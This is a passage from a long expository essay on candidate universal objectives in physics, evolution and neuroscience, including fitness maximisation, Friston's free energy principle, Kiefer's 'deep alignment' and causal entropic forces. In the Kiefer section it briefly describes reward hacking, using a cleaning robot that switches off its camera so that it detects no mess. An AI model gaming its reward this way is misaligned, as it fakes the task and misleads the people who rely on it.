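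Another problem with the measure is that slower ants count as more efficient, so the most efficient ant would barely move. If an ant's action is its kinetic energy multiplied by its travelling time, halving its speed over the same route quarters its kinetic energy and doubles its travelling time, which halves the action. The ordinary principle of least action avoids this by fixing the time of arrival.

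Brouillet and Georgiev expect total action to rise as a system grows, even while the action per event falls. They compare this to drivers who cover more miles when cars use less fuel. Both trends may be common, but someone still has to decide which quantity is the target and what counts as an event. Defining an event is easy for ants going to and from a nest but much harder for a flame.

### Werbos's universe

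Paul Werbos, an early developer of backpropagation (a method of training neural networks), made a remark close to Tyler's. In *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, he recalls a neuroscientist who objected to his theory that brains maximise utility. The neuroscientist said that even in physics the universe maximises a kind of utility function, and nobody thinks of the universe in human terms. Werbos took this as support for his theory and partly agreed about physics. He says the universe has "a kind of 'utility function'", the Lagrangian, which is the quantity you add up to get the action.

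Werbos himself doubts that the universe maximises it. He mentions debates between Hamilton and Lagrange about whether the universe maximises the quantity, minimises it or does something in between. They can't have debated this, because Lagrange died when Hamilton was seven, but the question is a good one. Multiplying a person's utility function by −1 reverses all her preferences, whereas multiplying the Lagrangian by −1 leaves the same paths stationary and the classical laws of motion unchanged. The commuter's utility function also ranks arriving dry above arriving soaked, while the Lagrangian compares only histories that have the same ending.

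None of these candidates is a single optimisation target that you could calculate for every system before watching it. Physicists can often write down the action in advance, but it doesn't pick out a final state that the system moves towards. Rattling predicts which states some systems will spend their time in, but you have to measure it separately for each system and each drive, and it can fail if the motion isn't messy enough. Rupe and Crutchfield concluded in 2023 that no general theory predicts which patterns will emerge far from equilibrium, and Calvert's later proof covers only one class of networks.

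## Fitness as the target of natural selection

Dawkins proposed that living things maximise DNA survival. Biologists more often use fitness, the expected number of offspring of an organism or type in a given environment and population. You can count offspring, but you still have to decide whose fitness matters, and the answers conflict.

Some wild mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype. An ordinary gene gets into about half of a male's offspring, but a male with one t haplotype often passes it to 90% or more, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies usually die as embryos or, if male, can't reproduce. The t haplotype therefore gets copied more often even though it leaves mice with fewer offspring.

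An organism can also spread its genes by helping relatives. Inclusive fitness, which the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964, adds the offspring an organism has by its own efforts to the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help. The extra offspring are weighted by how closely the organism is related to the relative it helped, and the weight for a full sister is 1/2. If a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more, its inclusive fitness rises by 3 × 1/2 − 1, or 0.5.

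Even the genes inside one organism don't share a target. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) derives a different quantity to maximise for each pattern of inheritance. Genes on the Y chromosome pass only from father to son, so daughters do nothing to spread them. Most plants pass on the DNA in their mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy from food) through seeds but not pollen. In wild thyme, some mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, and some genes in the cell's nucleus restore pollen production. "DNA survival" therefore covers many goals, which compete inside a single thyme plant as well as between cheetahs and gazelles.

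### Fisher's theorem

A population's mean fitness looks like a more promising single target. In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he compared to the second law of thermodynamics. According to Fisher, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, many readers took the theorem to imply that mean fitness never falls, which would make mean fitness a Lyapunov function with the sign reversed.

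According to Grafen, Warren Ewens interpreted the theorem this way in the 1979 edition of his standard textbook and rejected it as false. In the 2004 edition, Ewens accepted a reading that George Price had proposed in 1972, under which the theorem is true but covers only part of the change in mean fitness.

The modern version relies on a gene's average effect. This is roughly how many extra offspring you would expect if you picked an individual at random and gave it one more copy of the gene. If you add up the average effects of each individual's genes, the variance of these totals is the additive genetic variance, σ². For generations that don't overlap, Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives the theorem as

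partial change in mean fitness = σ²/W

where W is the mean fitness before the change. The partial change is how much mean fitness would change if some genes became more common but every gene kept the same average effect. In Fisher's original version, which treats time as continuous, you don't divide by W. Some biologists, including Grafen, attribute the partial change to natural selection. Birch disagrees, because selection can also alter the average effects.

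Suppose a flask contains equal numbers of two strains of bacteria. Each cell of one strain leaves one descendant in the next generation, and each cell of the other leaves three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts an increase of 1/2. In the next generation, three quarters of the cells belong to the faster strain and mean fitness is 2.5, as predicted.

The prediction works because each strain's fitness stays the same. The theorem leaves out any change in how genes affect their carriers' fitness. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) adds terms for a worsening environment, crowding, mutation and stabilising selection, which favours middling values of a trait. These changes must eventually cancel the fitness gains the theorem describes. If a population's size is steady, each parent leaves one surviving offspring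 on average (counting a shared offspring as half), however well adapted the parents are. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* therefore estimates that the net improvement is likely to be about zero.

### How selection can lower mean fitness

Selection alone can also reduce mean fitness. Suppose animals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parents did, and crowding later thins out both types equally.

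If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator can expect 3x offspring and a defector 1 + 4x. The population mean is 1 + 3x − x².

| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |

Defectors have more offspring than cooperators in every mixture, so once a defector appears, its descendants take over. If defectors start as 1% of the population, they exceed 99% after 13 generations, and mean fitness falls from almost 3 to almost 1.

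Fisher's theorem still holds at every step. When half the population are cooperators, the mean number of offspring is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625, so the theorem gives an increase of 0.25. Cooperators then fall to a third of the population. If each type still had as many offspring as before, the mean would rise to 2.5. But with fewer cooperators to meet, a cooperator now has 1 offspring and a defector about 2.33, so the mean falls to 1.89. The theorem correctly gives the gain of 0.25 but leaves out the loss of 0.61 from having fewer cooperators to meet.

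One defence is that the theorem describes what selection would do in a constant environment, if "environment" includes how common each type is. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* uses the word in this broad sense. Birch answers that this makes the claim empty in cases like this one, because selection can't act without changing how common each type is. He seems to be right, since the only thing that changed in the example was the mix of animals, and that was due to selection.

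Each defector still maximises its own number of offspring, given what the others do. When all the others defect, an animal has 1 offspring if it defects and none if it cooperates. Yet the population has the lowest possible mean fitness. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) uses cases like this to distinguish maximising individual fitness from maximising the population's mean fitness. It also notes that a population can reach its highest mean fitness while some of its members would do better in a different equilibrium.

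Mean fitness can fall even if an animal's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Birch cites a 1964 model by Patrick Moran in which fitness depends on two genes in combination. Sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations, so the offspring of the fittest parents may be less fit.

Selection can even lead a population to a fitness minimum. Suppose medium-sized seeds are the most common, and birds evolve medium-sized beaks to eat them. Competition for those seeds may become so fierce that a bird with either a slightly larger or a slightly smaller beak would do better. The population is then at a local fitness minimum, and it may split into two.

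### Rock, paper, scissors

The prisoner's dilemma at least has a final state. In a population of three types that beat each other as in rock, paper, scissors, selection may never reach one. Let r, p and s be the shares of the three types, and suppose each win adds one offspring and each loss takes one away. In continuous time, the shares change as follows:

dr/dt = r(s − p)

dp/dt = p(r − s)

ds/dt = s(p − r)

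If the population starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, paper increases because it has plenty of rock to beat, and scissors decrease. Later, paper makes up 50%, then scissors, then rock again. The product of the three shares, r × p × s, never changes, so the population cycles forever instead of settling into an even mix.

Mean fitness stays constant because each animal's win is another's loss. Conley's theorem doesn't provide a better target. Small nudges could eventually carry this population from any mixture to any other, so a complete Lyapunov function must have the same value for every mixture.

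Birch cites a similar cycle that Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found in the side-blotched lizards of California. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males but lose matings to yellow-throated males, which resemble females and sneak past them. Blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow-throated males away.

### Organisms as maximisers

Alan Grafen's formal Darwinism project is the most thorough defence of the idea that organisms act as if they were maximising fitness. Grafen thinks the examples of falling mean fitness are irrelevant, because a biologist who explains the shape of an eye compares it with other shapes the eye could have, rather than comparing populations. *The formal darwinism project in outline* argues that Lyapunov functions don't represent what biologists mean by fitness maximisation.

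His argument connects two pieces of mathematics. The first is a form of Price's equation:

W Δp = Cov(w, p)

Here p is how much of a gene an individual carries, w is its number of offspring, Δp is the change in the gene's average frequency, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the gene tend to have more offspring. The second is the optimisation problem of finding the phenotype (the set of traits) with the highest fitness among those the organism could have.

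Grafen proves that if every individual has the best feasible phenotype, selection isn't changing the frequency of any gene, and no feasible alternative would spread if it appeared. Conversely, he proves that if selection isn't changing the frequency of any gene that could conceivably exist, and no feasible alternative would spread, then every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

When luck affects reproduction, natural selection tends to favour traits that maximise the expected value of an organism's number of offspring divided by the population's average in the same conditions. An extra offspring in a bad year, when the average is 1, counts four times as much as one in a good year, when the average is 4. Selection favours the same quantity for all traits whose genes are inherited in the same way, which would explain why an animal's liver, heart and brain usually work together as if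 they had a common goal.

The basic proofs assume that there is no mutation, that genes have a fair chance of entering each sperm or egg, and that organisms don't affect one another's reproduction. Grafen extended them to social behaviour in 2006, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise. Birch points out that this version still excludes cases where a type's fitness depends on how common it is.

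The proofs may not matter much in practice, because a population can satisfy Grafen's conditions without being stable. Birch shows this with a case like sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection from malaria, and two copies cause the anaemia. If everyone in a malarial region has exactly one copy, they all have the best available phenotype, so Grafen's conditions hold. But about a quarter of their children will have two copies, and another quarter will have none.

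Gene frequencies can also stop changing while many individuals remain below maximum fitness. The sickle-cell gene eventually settles at a steady frequency, but many people still have two copies, which cause anaemia, or none, which leaves them without its protection against malaria. Grafen's theorem still holds because it covers hypothetical genes as well as real ones, and a gene that protected everyone without causing anaemia would spread if it arose, though such a gene need not exist.

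Okasha and Paternotte conclude that Grafen's results would still be true in a world where genetic obstacles were everywhere and organisms were badly designed, so the results can't justify biologists in assuming that organisms maximise fitness. If anything justifies that assumption, it is the success of research based on it. Orzack, in *A commentary on "The Formal Darwinism Project"*, likewise argues that theory alone can't establish how common optimal traits are. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, adds that when fitness depends on how common a type is, selection probably doesn't maximise even a quantity closely related to fitness.

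Grafen conceded in 2008 that his results don't directly show whether we should expect organisms to be optimal. He later made the stronger claim that, outside particular circumstances, there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximisation". In 2014 he replied to commentators in an article also called *The formal darwinism project in outline*, where he admitted some overselling and left open whether an optimisation problem is the right way to represent design. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, he says that people who think selection maximises nothing misunderstand what fitness maximisation means. That is a fair answer to people who cite falling mean fitness, but it doesn't answer Birch, because the sickle-cell example is about individuals.

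Peter Hammerstein's defence, which Birch also discusses, relies on the mutations that Grafen leaves out. Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the end of the line. The sickle-cell equilibrium could be a temporary stop, which the population would leave if a mutation protected people from malaria without causing sickle-cell disease. But the right mutation has to occur, and the environment has to stay the same long enough. If malaria disappeared first, the population would evolve towards a different endpoint. Birch suggests that biologists give up on a universal principle and look for the conditions under which selection produced an optimal trait in particular cases.

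### Drives and contraception

*The purpose of adaptation* defends the view that organisms appear as if fitness were their purpose, though they don't necessarily achieve it. Even where this is true, the organisms may not want fitness. For example, male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's back. The beetles inherited an attraction to shiny, dimpled, brown things because, before bottles existed, those things were nearly always females.

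Selection can favour only what affected reproduction in the past. An animal can taste sugar and feel cold, but it can't perceive how many descendants it will have, so it has inherited responses to sugar and cold. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers.

Contraception is the clearest example of humans pursuing something other than fitness. For most of human history, people who desired sex tended to have children whether or not they wanted any, so selection could spread the desire for sex without also spreading a desire for descendants. A couple using contraception can satisfy the desire for sex hundreds of times without conceiving or feeling that anything has gone wrong. If people were trying to maximise their fitness, they would avoid contraception, and men would compete to donate to sperm banks.

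Having fewer children can sometimes result in more grandchildren, because parents can look after each child better. But this can't explain couples who choose to have no children and don't devote themselves to nieces and nephews instead. If a wish for children is partly inherited, selection will probably make it more common, though wanting children isn't the same as wanting copies of your genes.

A utility function that describes this couple's choices may therefore give a high value to sex, sleep and holidays and no value to the number of gene copies they leave. Fitness still helps to explain where some of their preferences came from.

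### Persistence as the only goal

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jamie Freestone makes the broader claim that the only goal is self-perpetuation of any kind, not just reproduction. Bostrom and others treat survival as an instrumental goal, since an agent usually has to survive to achieve anything else. Freestone instead treats other goals as instrumental to survival. He argues that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so other goals last only if they help their owners to last. He admits that this is tautological, and he also thinks that all goals are illusory to some extent.

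The tautology describes a filter. If you leave glass bottles and newspapers in a garden for twenty years, you will probably find only the bottles. The filter explains why they remain, but the bottles had no preference for surviving and would do nothing to avoid being smashed. To show that something has persistence as a goal, you would have to change its circumstances and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to persist.

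Living things often pass this test, because copying and inheritance let the filter act repeatedly, so that useful responses accumulate. Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria release a signalling chemical, which builds up when they are crowded inside the squid, and they glow once it is concentrated enough. The squid uses their light as camouflage and feeds them sugar. Freestone thinks it would be backward to treat the bacteria's survival as a by-product of the glow, which is correct as an account of how the glow evolved. But the same bacteria also glow in a crowded laboratory flask, where there is no squid to feed them and the light only wastes energy. They respond to the concentration of the chemical even when glowing doesn't help them survive.

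It is also unclear what has to persist. When a honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting usually stays in the skin and the bee dies. Stinging may still help the colony survive, and with it many copies of the bee's genes. If "self-perpetuation" can refer to the bee, its genes or its colony, the theory can explain both a bee that stings and a bee that flies away.

Freestone's best argument is that nothing can pursue a goal without existing first. But being necessary for a goal doesn't make existence the goal. A violinist has to breathe to play, but that doesn't mean she plays in order to breathe. Existence may also be needed only briefly, as with a match that has to last only until it lights the stove. And some things last because people want them to, such as a painting in a museum.

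Freestone acknowledges that predators often eat so many of their prey that their own numbers crash, that a parasite can be virulent enough to wipe out both itself and its host, and that almost every species that ever lived is extinct. If persistence were a goal these creatures shared, they would have been remarkably bad at pursuing it. A filter doesn't require any creature to pursue anything, and most creatures can fail to pass through it.

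## Free energy in the sense of prediction error

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to describe persistence mathematically. His free energy principle holds that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it predicted what it would sense and acted to make those predictions come true. It thereby minimises variational free energy, an upper bound on how improbable an observation is under a model. Unlike thermodynamic free energy, this quantity has no physical units.

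Friston starts by dividing the world into internal states, external states, and the sensory and active states between them. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, give a cell's membrane as an example of an interface between inside and outside. In a fish, the internal states might be its brain activity, and the states in between might be those of its skin and muscles. The skin and muscles are a Markov blanket if, once you know their state, you could learn nothing more about the world outside from the state of the brain.

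The next step in the argument is that internal states track external ones. When the skin is dry, the brain is likely to be in a certain range of states, and the fish is likely to be out of the water. An observer who knew these connections could read the state of the brain as a belief about where the fish is. "Belief" here means only a set of probabilities, and some supporters attribute such beliefs to bacteria and plants.

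The last step is action. A fish that survives keeps returning to the narrow range of conditions in which fish can live, so those conditions are probable under its model. Its muscles help keep its observations within that range.

### A fish out of water

*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, which applies the theory to human societies, gives the standard formula:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

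Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state of the world and q(s) is the belief. The true posterior, p(s|o), is the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives for the hidden states after the observation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q ln(q/p) over all states. It measures the gap between the belief and the true posterior, and is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than the surprise.

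Suppose a fish's model gives a 90% probability that the fish is in water. Its skin feels dry 1% of the time in water and 99% of the time out of it. The probability of dry skin is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.108, and the surprise of dry skin is −ln 0.108, or 2.23. If the skin feels dry, the true posterior probability that the fish is out of the water is 0.099/0.108, or about 92%.

| Belief that it is out of the water | Gap | Surprise | Free energy |
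|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.92 | 2.23 | 4.15 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 2.23 | 2.82 |
| 92% | 0.00 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 2.23 | 2.31 |

The fish can reduce its free energy from 4.15 to 2.23 by changing its belief. To reduce it further, the fish has to change what it feels. If it flops back into the water and its skin feels wet, the surprise is only −ln 0.892, or 0.11.

The fish could simply minimise surprise, but surprise is usually too hard to calculate, because it involves every possible cause of the observation. You can rewrite free energy so that you need neither the surprise nor the true posterior:

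F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − (the average of ln p(o|s) under q)

The first term measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, p(s), which is the set of probabilities before the observation. The second measures how badly the belief accounts for the observation. In the top row of the table, the belief hasn't moved, so the first term is zero. The second term is 0.9 × 4.61 + 0.1 × 0.01, which is 4.15 as before.

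### The dark-room problem

A bird with the same kind of skin might have a model that gives only a 10% probability to the bird being in water. For the bird, wet skin has a surprise of 2.23 and dry skin 0.11, so it gets out of the water. The bird and the fish minimise the same expression, and only their priors differ. If you knew that an animal minimised free energy but didn't know its prior, you couldn't predict whether it would head for the water or away from it.

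The prior also explains how animals could minimise surprise without staying in a dark, silent room, where it might seem that nothing would surprise them. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston answers that his principle is about minimising H(s|m), the average surprise under the agent's own model, m, whereas the room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensory signals alone. An animal whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find the room surprising and leave. Animals adapted to caves stay in the dark, as you would expect from the theory. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some expectations are innate, including an aversion to dehydration and low blood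 sugar. A person who stayed in the room would therefore become thirsty within hours, which counts as a surprise.

This solves the problem by including the animal's goals in the prior. A fish on the deck of a boat has good reason to predict that it will stay there, but it flops about anyway. Its "expectation" of water works as a preference. The commuter's liking for dry walks was separate from the chance of rain, whereas here the same probabilities have to represent both what the animal wants and what it predicts. These can conflict. A dog that has lived in a cage for years should have learned to expect the cage, yet it may still run out when someone opens the door. To explain that, a modeller has to prevent experience from changing some of the dog's expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* acknowledges that the minimum of free energy depends on whether one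 assumes that the agent has such preferences.

Thornton imagines four robots built to film football to show how much their behaviour depends on their models. All of them minimise surprise, and each has a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first robot expects the colours of solid objects in a stadium, so it drives about to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second expects any picture to consist of blobs, so nothing surprises it and it does nothing. The third expects fine texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands the world much as people do, so it recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

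Friston replies that in any given environment only one model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. But the second robot has very low surprise and films nothing useful. A designer would reject it because she wants footage of the match, and the free energy does not include that goal.

Clark objects that many different animals live in the same wood, and asks which of them is optimal. Friston says one could rank them by the entropy of what they sense over time. That ranking would probably favour a tick, which has few senses and can wait on a grass stem for weeks, over an owl. It is hard to see why lower sensory entropy would make the tick better adapted.

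Clark also asks what determines the period over which to average. Friston answers that an agent that minimises free energy at every moment also minimises its average. This isn't true in general, because a choice now can affect later surprises. A fish in a shrinking pool will find today's water unsurprising, but it may have to cross dry mud today to be in water next week. Later versions of the theory deal with this by having agents choose between plans according to the free energy they expect from each.

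### Errors in the proofs

Friston's strongest claim is that nobody has to design or breed an agent to do any of this. In 2013 he offered a proof that if a system has a Markov blanket and a stable long-run pattern of behaviour, its internal states will appear to infer what is outside. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that several steps in the proof don't follow.

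One problem is that Friston's papers define the Markov blanket in two ways. Under the 2013 definition, the inside and the outside influence each other only through the states in between. Later papers require the inside and outside to be statistically independent once you know those states. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that meet each definition without meeting the other. For example, two friends who communicate only by text message meet the first definition but not the second. They influence each other only through their phones, but knowing what is on the screens now doesn't make their moods independent, because both remember last week's argument.

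Some later versions add a condition that excludes certain circulating flows across the boundary. Biehl and colleagues show that combining this condition with the 2013 definition prevents sensory states from directly affecting internal states. That makes it doubtful whether these states are sensory.

The proof also needs a belief, determined by the internal states, whose free energy reproduces the way the system moves. Biehl and colleagues found systems for which no such belief exists. Where one does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the true posterior. Friston had argued that the gap between the two must be at its minimum, zero, because it doesn't change when the internal or active states change. But a gap can be constant without being zero, like the error of a clock that is always two hours slow.

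Friston and his co-authors responded in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to newer versions of the theory, because these versions attach the belief to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. But you could calculate that most likely state from the fish's skin and muscles without examining its brain, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the brain.

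Aguilera and colleagues tested the newer versions on about the simplest systems that could satisfy them, with weakly connected parts, random noise and linear equations. The required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings. In general, the influences across the boundary had to be symmetrical, so that the skin affected the brain just as the brain affected the skin, which is true of few living things. They also found that internal states can track external ones with or without a Markov blanket, so the tracking isn't evidence of a special boundary.

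Aguilera and colleagues also object that the free energy calculation can fail to predict what a system does. The mathematics describes the average rate at which a system changes when its blanket is in a given state. A ferry that goes back and forth across a lake all day has an average velocity of zero in the middle of the lake, because half the crossings go each way, but it never stops there. To know which way it is heading, you need to know where it set out from. Aguilera and colleagues show that the free energy calculation similarly discards a system's history, and in their simulations it soon diverged from what the system did. In the simplest approximation, the calculation matched the system's behaviour only if there was no noise and the agent observed its surroundings without affecting them.

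Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, grant that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state changes. They argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpreted surprise and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum, but say the criticism improved their field's understanding of what the principle covers. Some defenders now claim only that inference appears on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which reveals little about what a particular animal will do.

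A former student of Friston's recalls in the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) that the free energy principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous support. The thesis sets out to provide that support.

### A testable claim or a way of modelling

In the 2012 conversation, Friston said the tautology in his principle was deliberate. Organisms exist because they avoid surprising states, and states are unsurprising if surviving organisms are often in them. He compared this to saying that an animal is here because it is fit and fit because it is here. Like Freestone's claim about persistence, this describes a filter and is open to the triviality objection.

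Friston thought his principle added something to the tautology. He argued that because free energy is a bound on surprise, the principle implies that adaptive agents must perform some kind of perceptual inference. That would be a substantial result, but it depends on the step that Biehl and colleagues later showed to be invalid in the 2013 proof.

He also compared the principle to least action, which can't give you the path of a planet or the course of a river until you specify the forces. Similarly, a biologist has to supply a model of the animal before predicting anything from the free energy principle. On this account, the principle is a way of modelling, and the testable claims come from the specific models. Psychologists can check, for example, whether a model in which the brain passes on prediction errors fits what people see when each eye gets a different picture. Aguilera and colleagues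 note that such theories don't depend entirely on the general mathematics. Equally, a good model of vision would be little evidence that bacteria or plants minimise free energy.

Defenders don't always keep to this modest reading. *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model, and a researcher can use it without claiming that the boundary exists in nature. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The paper argues that people use evidence for Pearl blankets to support conclusions that need Friston blankets, which require further assumptions about what exists.

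Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree about the danger but think the distinction is too sharp, because intermediate positions exist. A cell membrane, for instance, is both a physical barrier and a convenient place to draw a boundary. But a convenient boundary isn't enough to support the claim that nature has a single target, because drawing the boundary elsewhere could give the same matter a different model and therefore a different goal.

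### Deep alignment

Engineers can still build an AI that minimises free energy, despite the errors in the proofs. Biehl and colleagues say their criticisms don't apply if you assume such an agent from the start. Researchers already design agents this way, under the name active inference. The engineer has to choose what the agent expects, because the free energy principle doesn't specify it. The same program will heat a house if it is set to expect 20 °C and run a freezer if it is set to expect −18 °C.

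In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) uses "deep" alignment to mean that an AI has the right kind of motivation to value anything at all. He sees some advantage in targets with a set point, because a machine that keeps the number of paperclips steady seems less dangerous than one that makes as many as it can. But he thinks no program running on an ordinary digital computer can have real motives.

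Kiefer starts from the fact that variational free energy can be written as an energy minus an entropy, much like thermodynamic free energy. Minimising it therefore means maximising entropy under constraints, which include what the agent knows and prefers. In the example of the fish with dry skin, these constraints shift the optimal belief from 50%, which has the most entropy, to 92%, which has the least free energy. Kiefer gives a similar account of other proposed goals, including empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its later observations.

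Kiefer then argues that living things maximise entropy physically, while digital agents only simulate doing so. A digital computer depends on random fluctuations being too small to turn a 1 into a 0. He thinks that in a living body small fluctuations build up into large-scale behaviour, and that this is the source of desire, curiosity and the ability to outgrow one's goals. A person can change her habits or even unlearn an inborn fear, whereas a program that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by the goal it already has.

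Kiefer uses this to explain reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when it detects no mess may switch off its camera. He believes that maximising physical entropy would generally prevent such short-sighted behaviour. But humans are made of the right material and still become addicted to drugs, which Kiefer himself treats as a form of reward hacking. Noisier hardware would make a cleaning robot less predictable without giving it any obvious reason to keep the room clean.

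Kiefer accepts that, on his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He doesn't consider this a refutation, because he claims only that the motivation they share is necessary for genuine alignment. Agreement about particular values also depends on factors such as culture, learning and the scale at which an agent acts. But deep alignment leaves out most of what people want from an aligned AI, since even a mosquito that bites people would have it.

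His view is close to Tyler's in one respect, since he describes life as a "higher-order fire" and finds the same tendency towards entropy in flames, organisms and minds. He also switches between maximising entropy under constraints and producing entropy, although a system can do the first without producing entropy as fast as possible. His practical advice is much more cautious than Tyler's, as he would create complex synthetic life only for an extremely good reason.

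### Subjective functions

The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2025) doubts that a single ultimate objective exists. *Subjective functions* suggests that searching for one may be misguided, because an important part of human intelligence is the ability to invent new objectives. Gershman accepts that natural selection produced all biological intelligence but says this does little in practice to explain how intelligence works.

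His alternative is a subjective function, which an agent uses to choose its goals and which depends on the agent's own state. The one he studies is expected prediction error:

U = V − V̂

V is the reward the agent would get on average by pursuing a goal, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. Suppose a pianist correctly expects a satisfaction of 8 from a piece she knows well. She expects 3 from a new piece but would get 7. The expected prediction errors are 0 and 4, so she practises the new piece. Once she has learned it, her estimate rises to 7 and the error falls to zero, so she looks for something else.

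Gershman also allows a mixture of value and prediction error. If each has a weight of one half, the familiar piece scores 4 and the new one scores 5.5 at first. Once she has mastered the new piece, it scores 3.5, and she goes back to the familiar one unless there is something better to learn.

An agent could seek prediction errors as the pianist does and still avoid them in Friston's sense, because the errors are of different kinds. Gershman's are rewards that turn out better than the agent estimated, and Friston's are observations that are improbable under the agent's model.

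To choose goals this way, the agent has to anticipate that a goal will turn out better than its own estimate without immediately correcting the estimate. If the pianist knew that the new piece would give her 7, she would estimate 7 instead of 3 and expect no error. Gershman avoids this by holding the estimate fixed, or letting it change only slowly, while the agent calculates its errors.

Some of the evidence fits the theory well. People often prefer wages that rise over time to wages that fall but add up to more, and in one gambling experiment, people's momentary happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. Other evidence fits only with extra assumptions. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons chose an option that gave food half the time over one that always gave food, provided that coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Yet people at risk of Huntington's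 disease often avoid a test that would show whether they will get it. Gershman explains the first case by supposing that the pigeons underestimate the reward, and the second by people's overoptimism. There is separate evidence that people at risk are too optimistic, but the pigeons' pessimism is a hypothesis. Without an independent measure of what an animal expects, the theory could accommodate either choice.

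You could object that expected prediction error is itself an ultimate objective, one level up. Gershman answers that it can't be universal, because it depends on the agent's internal state. But Friston's surprise depends on the agent's model, so this answer doesn't distinguish the two. It is better to answer that Gershman doesn't claim every agent has to follow this objective. Other subjective functions are possible, and he recommends this one for practical reasons. For example, it leads an agent to try many goals and is hard to satisfy by self-deception. If the pianist persuaded herself that every piece was wonderful, her estimates would rise to match and her expected prediction error would fall to zero.

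## Keeping future options open

Gershman's pianist looks for rewards that will turn out better than she estimates. An agent could also prepare for goals it doesn't have yet by keeping as many options open as possible. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no wine to open and haven't worked out how owning one would change their lives. If organisms or physical systems in general behave this way, the range of open futures is another candidate for nature's utility function.

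### Forces from future paths

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more ways to lie crumpled than to lie straight. Physicists call this an entropic force. It pushes a system towards states with more microscopic arrangements. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a similar force that depends on future paths instead of present arrangements:

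S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

F = T ∇S

X is the system's present state, and the integral covers every path the system might take from there over the next τ seconds. S is high if the system could follow many different paths with similar probability. ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. F therefore pushes the system towards states with more possible futures. F is zero if τ is zero or if every position is alike. It is also zero if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because each state then has only one future.

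Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple systems. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre, away from the walls. In the second, a pole hung from a cart and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced, which fits the theory because an upright pole can easily move to any other angle.

The third simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. One small disc sat in a tube too narrow for a large disc to enter. The large disc, which was under the force, knocked another small disc into the tube. This freed the first one, and the large disc could then push it around. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled an object within their reach by pushing down together on the two ends of a string.

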